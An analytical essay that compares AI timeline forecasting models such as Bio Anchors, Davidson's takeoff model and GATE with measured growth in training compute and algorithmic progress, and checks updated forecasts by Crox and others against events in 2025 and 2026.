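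GATE's main addition is that investment responds to what AI will be worth. Davidson assumed growth rates for spending, but in GATE a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, runs the world economy to maximize people's benefit from consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and splits the available compute between training new models and running existing ones. The planner values future consumption less than present consumption, and faces costs that rise steeply if it expands the chip supply too quickly.

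By default, the planner also knows exactly how much compute full automation takes and spends accordingly. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. If AI could eventually do all the work people are now paid for, even a huge investment in getting there sooner would pay for itself.

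Potlogea and Ho did not believe these outputs. With its default settings, the model predicted that the world economy would grow by 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. They tried adding investors who are unsure how much work AI can automate, companies that capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. The first two together reduced initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Even with all three, growth passed 30% a year around the point of full automation.

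Potlogea and Ho concluded that the world may be investing too little in AI. This doesn't follow easily from their model, because its planner starts from a compute requirement that nobody knows and assumes that enough compute can automate every task. Companies choosing budgets in 2025 could reasonably doubt both the requirement and the assumption. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

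Some critics thought GATE was too aggressive because it leaves out obstacles such as robotics and the slow spread of new technology. Others thought it was too conservative because it prevents AI from rapidly improving its own software without much growth in the wider economy. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying general patterns and doesn't present its outputs as forecasts. Its 2025 impact report lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as further work.

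GATE's contribution is therefore to show how strongly spending should respond to the requirement. It adds no new evidence about the requirement itself.

### The estimates with the same algorithms

The published figures assume algorithms from different years. To compare them, we can use the rate of algorithmic progress that GATE cites, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Converting to 2023 algorithms lowers a requirement stated for 2020 algorithms by 1.2 orders of magnitude and raises one stated for 2025 algorithms by 0.8.

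| Estimate | Target | Central value (FLOP) and base year | Central value, 2023 algorithms | Range, 2023 algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bio Anchors | TAI | 10^35 (2020) | 10^33.8 | 10^27 to 10^40, medians of the anchors |
| Full Takeoff Model | AGI | 10^36 (2020) | 10^34.8 | 10^28 to 10^41, the same medians times ten |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | Convincing scientific papers | 10^34.7 (2023) | 10^34.7 | 10^26 to 10^44, 80% range |
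| Direct Approach, adjusted | Convincing scientific papers | 10^31.9 (2023) | 10^31.9 | 10^26 to 10^38, 80% range |
| Barnett's own view | TAI | 10^32 (2023) | 10^32 | 10^28 to 10^36, 80% range |
| GATE | AI that can do all tasks | 10^36.5 (2025) | 10^37.3 | 10^34 to 10^42, range open to users |

The Direct Approach rows extend the worked example by varying k and the slowdown while holding the scaling law fixed. They omit Epoch AI's correction for the fact that runs of 10^25 FLOP had not produced TAI. Including it would raise the low end.

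GATE's value is high partly because the model measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms but takes its requirement from a report that assumed 2020 algorithms. Five years of algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year would lower the requirement by 2 orders of magnitude, to 10^34.5. With 2023 algorithms, it would be 10^35.3.

With that correction, the brain-based estimates and the Direct Approach's upper bound are all within about 1.5 orders of magnitude of each other, but this agreement means little because the ranges are so wide. Estimating the requirement without the brain didn't make it more certain, since the Direct Approach's 80% range covers 18 orders of magnitude before the adjustment.

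### The assumptions after the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models allow a rough check on whether AI must be able to imitate a person over a long text to do long tasks competently. With the constants used above, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model that a human judge can distinguish from a person after about 700 tokens, or 500 words. A thousand times more effective compute extends this only to about 2,000 tokens. If AI could work competently only for as long as it could pass for a person, neither model could do much of a large software project.

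AI systems now complete such projects when the results are easy to check. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the tasks of this kind that AI completes half the time are around 20 times as long as those it completes half the time in METR's standard set. The author had expected a factor of about 4. In this kind of work, a program that passes its tests is useful whether or not it looks like a person wrote it. The Direct Approach's bound is therefore probably far too high for software, as Epoch AI said it might be. The evidence is weaker for research whose quality only experts can judge, which is the task Epoch AI used to set k.

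The same findings favour the view of Barnett's critic that AI research could speed up before AI transforms physical work. Software has advanced without depending on robots, and the Redwood author expected more useful AI to make progress faster in 2026 than in 2025. But the findings don't show whether 10^32 FLOP is the right requirement. A later method estimates that number, starting from the share of research tasks that AI already does.

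GATE's assumption that running a model for longer can replace some training has held up better than its planner. The reasoning models released since late 2024 rely on this, and a forecast that counts only the largest training run would miss part of their progress. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts one-year growth at 4.6 times for the capacity to run AI agents and 2.6 times for computing capacity. If the difference comes from using chips more efficiently, that efficiency rose about 80% in a year, close to the 70% a year at which software improves at the start of GATE's simulations.

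## How fast have compute and algorithms grown compared with the assumptions?

Cotra's Bio Anchors and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model both derive a date from an assumed growth rate for effective compute, which can now be checked against several years of data. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with measurements by Epoch AI and estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the model's original settings. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten used his work in a comparison that also covered Bio Anchors, and put the measured growth at 10.7-fold a year.

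Over five years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 100, while growth of 12-fold a year multiplies it by about 250,000.

### Why one total is 12 and the other 10.7

Both totals include an assumed threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so they differ only in the growth of physical compute. Crox used the overall trend in training compute, roughly 4-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten multiplied the growth rates of its three components. Epoch AI had found that, for leading models since 2018, the number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Rounded to one decimal place, these rates multiply to 3.57, and tripling that for algorithmic progress gives 10.7.

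The direct trend in the same analysis is 4.17-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to gaps in the data, because the number of chips and the run length are not always known for the same models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct trend. Crox's total is therefore the better of the two.

Astral Codex Ten also says that Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold total growth a year. This looks like a mistake, since the same article gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute alone. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years (1.41-fold a year), FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years (1.32-fold a year), and algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Together, these give about 2.4-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5 that Crox found in Davidson's settings.

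### Physical compute was close to the forecast until 2025

Astral Codex Ten judged that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and hardware prices, ignored run length, and were badly wrong about algorithms. But the measured figure it compares with their spending assumptions seems to be growth in the number of chips. Spending in dollars has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020.

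Bio Anchors also covers run length indirectly, through Cotra's spending figures, because a run that lasts twice as long costs twice as much in chip rental. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models grew longer by a factor of about 1.4 each year from 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

The table gives every input as a yearly multiple.

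| Input | Bio Anchors, 2019 to 2025 | Bio Anchors, after 2025 | Full Takeoff Model, just after wake-up | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Run length | Part of spending | Part of spending | Part of spending | 1.4 to 1.5, part of spending |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Physical compute | 4.0 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 to 5 |
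| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Effective compute | 5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 11 to 13 |

Bio Anchors has two columns because Cotra assumed that growth in spending would change sharply in 2025. She assumed the budget for the largest training run would rise a thousandfold between 2019 and 2025, then double every two years, or grow about 1.4 times a year. The 1.4 figure applies only from 2025, so it isn't comparable with measurements from earlier years.

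Her forecast of the level of training compute, made five years ahead, was very close for a quantity that grows several-fold a year. A billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, her figure for 2025, buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cotra's forecast of the compute used in the largest training run was about right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. She later said she had set FLOP per dollar almost ten times too low, so she must also have overestimated what the run would cost.

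Up to 2025, Bio Anchors underestimated growth in effective compute almost entirely because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Five years of algorithmic progress multiply effective compute by about 140 at the measured rate of 2.7-fold a year, but by less than 4 at Cotra's rate, a difference of about 1.6 orders of magnitude. After 2025, her forecast for physical compute slows to 1.9-fold growth a year, so the gap will widen much faster if the measured trend continues.

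Davidson's settings are harder to summarise in one number. The 2.5-fold rate comes from the online version of his model. In his written report, total growth is about 4.5-fold a year just after investors recognise AI's potential, when the largest training run more than doubles its share of the world's chips each year. Measured growth is well above that too, and the gap is again widest in algorithms.

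### The experiment behind the slow estimate

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one experiment at OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute it took in 2019 to match AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success at labelling photographs had set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

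Hernandez and Brown trained more than a dozen designs newer than AlexNet, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute each design needed by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes. They then kept only the designs that had needed the least compute of those available at the time.

| Network | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in FLOP per pass | Total reduction in compute |
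| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

A 44-fold reduction in seven years means the compute halved about every 16 months, or efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. At the original pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved 11-fold in that time.

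The measured gain depends on details of the procedure. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the later networks' learning rates, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

They thought the figure was too low as a measure of progress in AI generally, because the experiment leaves out the gain from inventing AlexNet. Matching AlexNet by enlarging earlier systems might have taken a vast amount of compute. They guessed that the first appearance of a new ability could represent a 100-fold gain or more.

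Their few results from other fields also pointed to faster progress. In machine translation, the Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, which means the compute needed halved every six months. Gains in the games Go and Dota 2 were faster still, though each came from a single research group over a year or less.

Cotra instead lengthened the halving time to two to three years. Besides AlexNet, she had evidence that software for a class of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and a survey of six older fields that suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She discounted all this evidence because it came from narrow problems.

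Cotra's adjustment explains only about a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. It lowered the AlexNet experiment's 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold, but later measurements of language models gave 2.7-fold. Her estimate would therefore have been much too slow even if she had used the AlexNet figure unchanged.

Astral Codex Ten attributes this to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, for which researchers had already found most of the savings, while harder targets leave more room for improvement. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, discussed below, makes a similar point. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and tried a stricter target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50. The halving time was 17 months, almost the same as for AlexNet. They called this check shallow, and it compares only two networks, but it makes the explanation less certain than Astral Codex Ten suggests.

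### What later studies measured

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) also studied image recognition, but it fitted a statistical relation between performance, compute and publication year, so its estimate did not depend on one chosen level of accuracy. It found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, a 2.5-fold increase each year. Estimates of yearly progress in the same field can therefore be 1.7-fold or 2.5-fold, depending on how researchers measure it.

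The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They allowed each parameter and each token of training data to count for more in later years. Because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the two gains add up:

g(effective compute) = g(effective parameters) + g(effective data)

In the preferred model, better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months. That is 2.7-fold growth a year, which forecasters round to 3. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Over a decade, the fastest rate in that interval gives a gain of about 100 million-fold, and the slowest about 300-fold. A forecast that uses a fixed value of 3 leaves out most of this uncertainty. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns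 to predict text.

Later estimates are higher and even less certain. In December 2025, Epoch AI put algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated catch-up progress at 16- to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability.

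Catch-up progress differs from the rate that a timeline model needs. A developer who follows the leader can match an ability with less compute by training a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. This doesn't help a company trying to build what nobody has built yet, so the MIRI figure should not be used unadjusted in Davidson's model, where software multiplies the compute of the largest run. But catch-up measurements also leave out the advances that first made the ability possible, which Hernandez and Brown thought might be the larger part of algorithmic progress.

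By another estimate, the price of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that most of this decline comes from distillation, in which small models are trained on the output of the best models and so improve as those do. If so, the similarity between this rate and the estimate for training is largely a coincidence.

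### Can one number describe algorithmic progress?

Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency on the AlexNet task. They labelled this the more speculative part of their work because it applies a gain measured on small image classifiers to the largest systems of the day. Every model in this tradition likewise applies efficiency gains measured on smaller systems to the largest ones.

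Treating algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on compute works only if a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the largest gains in language models depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, ten years of algorithmic progress might improve efficiency only 20-fold (1.35-fold per year), less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. An earlier estimate for the whole field was 22,000-fold (2.7-fold per year).

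Most of the gain comes from the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023 compute budgets, the switch produced a 352-fold gain, which is 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from the Chinchilla correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. On this account, progress came in a couple of large jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them.

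The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so algorithms can seem to improve even when nobody has changed them. Suppose the advantage is proportional to C^0.18, where C is the compute of the run, as in the comparison that Davidson's reviewer cited. If C grows 5-fold a year, the advantage grows by a factor of 5^0.18, or 1.34, each year. In a statistical fit that starts with LSTMs, this appears as algorithmic progress of 34% a year. That part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing, but the old models treat compute and algorithmic progress as separate terms.

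The base year matters too. Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model measure algorithmic progress from the early 2020s, when developers had already adopted the Transformer. A rate of progress that comes mostly from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer is a poor guide to how much Transformers have improved since 2020.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* tries to estimate that improvement directly. Its author, who claims no expertise in training language models, allows:

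- 2 to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token
- less than 1.5-fold for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined
- perhaps 2-fold for everything they left out

Progress in the core learning algorithm totals under 10-fold since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. That is about 30% a year, the rate Cotra assumed. If the essay is right, her number was a fair estimate of this kind of progress, and what she missed was outside the core algorithm.

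Forecasters also need to account for improvements outside the core algorithm. Cotra needed to know how the compute required for a fixed level of performance would fall, and better training data reduces it too. In the essay's own test case, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 with nanochat, a small open project. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs does not explain any of the difference in cost.

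The cost fell about 600-fold, which the essay divides roughly as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| More efficient use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

Only the changes in the second and fourth rows reduce the number of FLOP. Together they cut it 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as in the AlexNet experiment. The split between rows is guesswork and GPT-2 was a small model, so the higher estimates could still be right. But the result suggests that Cotra's 1.3-fold a year was too low, even without counting any gain over the LSTM, and that data contributed at least as much as algorithms.

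The efficiency estimate in the third row overlaps with growth in physical compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, and he included better use of hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share of their theoretical speed that it can use falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60% with better software, that 1.5-fold gain already appears in the company's physical compute. Multiplying Amodei's 4 by Epoch AI's 5 for compute growth would count it twice.

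The multiplier doesn't capture other advances well because they don't reduce the compute needed to match an earlier result. Techniques for long context let a model work with far more text at once. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, produced the reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on some benchmarks these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. The gain may be slight on other tasks.

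In principle, any such gain can be expressed as "equivalent compute", the compute the old method would have needed to do as well. A 2020 language model might have needed an absurdly large amount to solve a hard mathematics problem, if it could have solved it at all. Hernandez and Brown warned that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers with little meaning, and advised showing how performance changes with compute instead of reducing the comparison to one factor.

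A single multiplier is useful for comparing models of the same kind over a few years, on the same tasks and at similar scale, but the old forecasts apply it across a dozen orders of magnitude and to all cognitive work. Measured progress has been faster than they assumed on nearly every definition. The size of the error ranges from almost nothing for core algorithms to several orders of magnitude over a decade for broad capability. Replacing 1.3 with 3 moves the estimate in the right direction, but any single number is too precise given that range.

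### The largest training runs since 2025

Physical compute has become harder to measure, though it was expected to be the easy part. Epoch AI's 5-fold trend has a 90% interval of 4 to 6 and describes growth of about 10,000-fold since 2020 among the top models. Such trends depend on choices about what to count. In its analysis of frontier models over a longer period, Epoch AI left out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which used most of their compute to play simulated games. Including them makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower.

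The trend is weakest in the most recent data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Epoch AI, the company concentrated on scaling up post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, on a smaller model. A forecaster who tracks only the largest training run would record no progress, even though GPT-5 was the better model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

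In July 2026, a year after its release, Grok 4 was still the largest training run of known size. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the companies can say whether a run that large has taken place. The lack of a larger known figure is due to secrecy at least as much as to any slowdown.

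Outsiders can still count the AI chips sold each quarter, whose total computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. A single supplier's shipments can grow much faster for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Companies use these chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training. Sales therefore show that the industry has far more compute to use each year, but not how much of it goes into any one model, which both Bio Anchors and the Full Takeoff Model depend on.

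## Do the old models give a credible date once their inputs are corrected?

The natural way to correct the Full Takeoff Model is to rerun it with the measured growth of effective compute, about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. John Crox did this in early 2025 in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a post on the forum LessWrong. His overall estimate for full automation of the economy was 2030, compared with around 2040 in the online version of the model.

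Crox entered the measured growth rates, and he cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He also reported the effect of each change alone.

| Change | Training requirement (FLOP) | Yearly growth | Date by simple division | Date from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
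| None | 10^36 | 2.5-fold | 2047 | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | 10^36 | 12-fold | 2033 | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2 × 10^32 | 2.5-fold | 2038 | 2032 |
| Both | 2 × 10^32 | 12-fold | late 2029 | late 2028 |

Simple division gives a check on the dates that uses no economics. Crox estimated that the best systems at the end of 2024 had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train, relative to the algorithms of 2022. Reaching 2 × 10^32 requires another 5.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.9 years at 12-fold growth (1.08 orders of magnitude) a year. With both changes made, Davidson's full simulation of investment and automation gets there only about a year sooner, because AI speeds up research towards the end.

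The simulation matters more when growth is slow, since investors and AI then have longer to affect the outcome. With measured growth alone, it gives a later date than simple division does, probably because a training run in the model can use at most 10% of the world's chips, and faster growth reaches that limit sooner.

Crox attributed about half of the total change to the growth rates, but that share depends on which change is entered first. Entering the growth rates first moves the date by five or six years, compared with only three or four if the requirement has already been lowered.

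Davidson's model gives late 2034 with Epoch AI's numbers alone. Astral Codex Ten later reported that the model gives 2030 with those numbers, but that date also requires Crox's judgement about research tasks.

Crox could match the measured software gain, about 3x a year, by assuming either faster growth in research effort or higher returns to research. He kept the returns at 1.25 and raised the growth of research effort from 18% to 140% a year, which gives a yearly gain of 2.4^1.25, or about 3x. If he had left that growth at 18%, he would have needed returns above 6. The choice matters once AI starts doing research, because with returns that high the extra effort would speed up software progress far more. Crox made the more cautious choice, and Epoch AI's separate estimates of the returns support it.

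### Where the lower requirement comes from

Crox got from current systems to the new requirement in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Allowing for better algorithms since 2022 raises this to 5 × 10^26. For OpenAI's o1, Crox guessed the size from the price of using it and got about 10^27.
2. Systems of this kind can automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.
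3. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 2 OOMs, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. A system at 2.5% has covered about 0.7 of these 6 OOMs and has 5.3 left.
4. Adding 5.3 OOMs to 10^27 gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

The evidence for the second step was thin. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, had found in July 2024 that two leading models could handle tasks at about the level of a fairly good researcher working for 30 minutes. On its later test RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the models of late 2024 matched human researchers given about four hours, though people improved much more with more time. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers, who agreed that software engineering would be automated first but disagreed about when.

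The model needs the share of research tasks weighted by what people earn from them, and none of this measures it. Crox called his range of 1% to 10% "hard to ground empirically". As a check, he reasoned that if AI did 1% of the work of a researcher paid $500,000 a year, the researcher should be willing to pay roughly $500 a month for it. He thought the true figure was probably higher, but that was also a guess.

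The share has a modest effect on the date, which helps Crox's case. The table repeats the simple division for several shares and several sizes of the gap between 1% and 100% of tasks. It assumes 12-fold growth from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 and, like Davidson's model, places a third of the gap below 20%.

| Gap from 1% to 100% | 1% automated in 2024 | 2.5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 OOMs | early 2029 | late 2028 | early 2028 |
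| 6 OOMs | mid-2030 | late 2029 | early 2029 |
| 8 OOMs | mid-2032 | late 2031 | mid-2030 |
| 12 OOMs | early 2036 | late 2034 | early 2033 |

With a gap of 6 OOMs, changing the estimate of what AI could do in 2024 by a factor of ten moves the date by less than a year and a half, while doubling the gap moves it by four to six years. Crox's date therefore depends most on the gap, which he took unchanged from Davidson.

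Davidson thought the stretch below 20% was probably at least as long as the one above it. If both are 4 orders of magnitude, Crox's 2.5% implies a requirement of about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, and the date calculated by division becomes early 2031.

A forecaster could also accept the 2.5% and keep the requirement at 10^36 FLOP. In Davidson's original settings, AI needs about 10^30 FLOP to do 1% of tasks. If it already did 2.5% at 10^27, some number in those settings is wrong, and Crox assumed it was the requirement. But the original requirement fits the observation equally well if the gap from 1% to 100% is 10 OOMs. The gap from 20% to 100% would then be 6.7 OOMs, within the range of 1 to 8 that Davidson considered plausible. The date by division would be 2033, more than three years later than under Crox's assumption.

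### Three scenarios and what happened

The online model does not allow fine adjustments, so Crox worked out three scenarios in spreadsheets. The scenarios leave out AI's help with research until about the last year before full automation, and he added it by hand for that period.

| | Conservative | Central | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research tasks automated in 2024 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
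| Gap from 1% to 100% | 8 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in physical compute | Falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold | Falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold | Stays at the current rate |
| Yearly algorithmic progress | 1.5-fold | 3-fold, later 2.25-fold | 3-fold |
| Full automation | 2035 | 2027 to 2028 | 2026 |

The headline date of 2030 is the mean of these three. Without the conservative scenario, which Crox described as one in which deep learning hits a wall, the mean would be about 2027. He gave no probabilities for the scenarios, so 2030 isn't a median forecast like Cotra's or Davidson's.

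Some of the near-term predictions can now be checked. In the central scenario, revenue at the leading AI companies grows 3 to 10 times in 2025, and in the aggressive one it grows 10 times or more. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). OpenAI is only one company, but its growth of a little over threefold is within the central range, near the bottom, and far below the aggressive one.

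The central scenario also had AI able to automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. This prediction matters most, but nobody has a good measurement of it. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision, at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. Neither figure can be used directly in the model, because writing code is only part of research, and leading research requires more than being able to automate a task.

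Crox expected a surge of investment and mass layoffs in some industries in 2026. The investment came, with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planning to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* by Tom's Hardware (2026). Mass layoffs are harder to find, though Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

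Crox probably set the cost of data centres too low. In his central scenario, the AI of 2027 is trained in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a reader questioned this figure, Crox agreed that the data centres would probably cost more. He added that the comparison is awkward, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024. If a single run takes around 5% of a company's compute budget instead of half, the total budget is a poor guide to the size of the run.

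The aggressive scenario has AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which looks almost certain not to happen with less than three months left. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, while people still direct it and set the priorities. One of the signs Crox listed for this scenario was mathematics papers in which AI did most of the research, which he expected shortly after the end of 2025. They came later, in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

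The central scenario has done reasonably well so far, but revenue and investment would probably have grown about as fast if the compute requirement were 10^36 FLOP. Their growth supports the faster growth rates but is little evidence about the requirement, which was the doubtful part.

### Was only one number wrong?

In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used Crox's results to defend Bio Anchors. He argued that Cotra got the hard parts right: larger data centres drove progress, better algorithms acted like a multiple of compute, and no new paradigm upset the trend. In his view, her date was about twenty years too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He had been more guarded in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the same method, where he said only that the report had moved his opinion by more than zero.

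The medium-horizon case from earlier supports his claim. On the simplified trend lines, it reaches its compute requirement in 2046. Raising algorithmic progress to threefold a year, with nothing else changed, brings that date forward to about 2032.

However, this requires algorithms to improve by almost 6 orders of magnitude, and Cotra had set the limit for that anchor at 3. If we keep her limit, algorithms stop improving in 2026 and the crossing comes in late 2043, less than three years earlier than before. Correcting the model therefore requires changing both the rate of algorithmic progress and its limit. Measurements support the new rate, but nobody can measure how much improvement is left.

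Another defender of compute-based forecasting, commenting on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called it a bad way to forecast timelines but better than all the others. He thought the dates in Bio Anchors were too late mainly because the model ignored the help that AI gives to AI research. Alexander's explanation fits the evidence better. Davidson's model already included that help, yet entering the growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025 still moves his date by five or six years, and that growth came almost entirely from human researchers and investors.

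Alexander also thought that the strange anchors had done little harm. The lowest and highest roughly cancel, and the model gives nearly the same date with only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He acknowledged that this might be luck. One critic replied that the cancelling should worry people, because averaging estimates reduces random errors only if the process that produced them is sound. The critic argued that if that process also produced an estimate from the nervous systems of ancient worms, the middle estimates are suspect too.

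The two also disagree about whether a new paradigm has arrived. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had argued in 2021 that some discovery would make the calculation irrelevant before its forecast came true. Alexander thinks the reasoning models of 2024 changed the trend too little to matter on a scale of a dozen OOMs. His critic thinks they are the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4 even though it used at most about one OOM more training compute, compared with two OOMs for earlier generations.

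A reader answered that letting models think for longer gave about two years of progress at almost no cost. The reader added that it soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long. If that is right, the bend changes the date by a couple of years but does not invalidate the method. Alexander still concedes part of Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better, and that reasoning held up even though the first possibility came true.

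### Can the model return any date?

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that Bio Anchors has so many adjustable numbers that users can get whatever date they already find plausible. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, written about two years after Bio Anchors, shows how far changing only the settings of Cotra's model can move the date.

| Setting | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal view |
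| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Size of the model relative to the brain, in OOMs | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Weight of the short-horizon anchor | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Weight of the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

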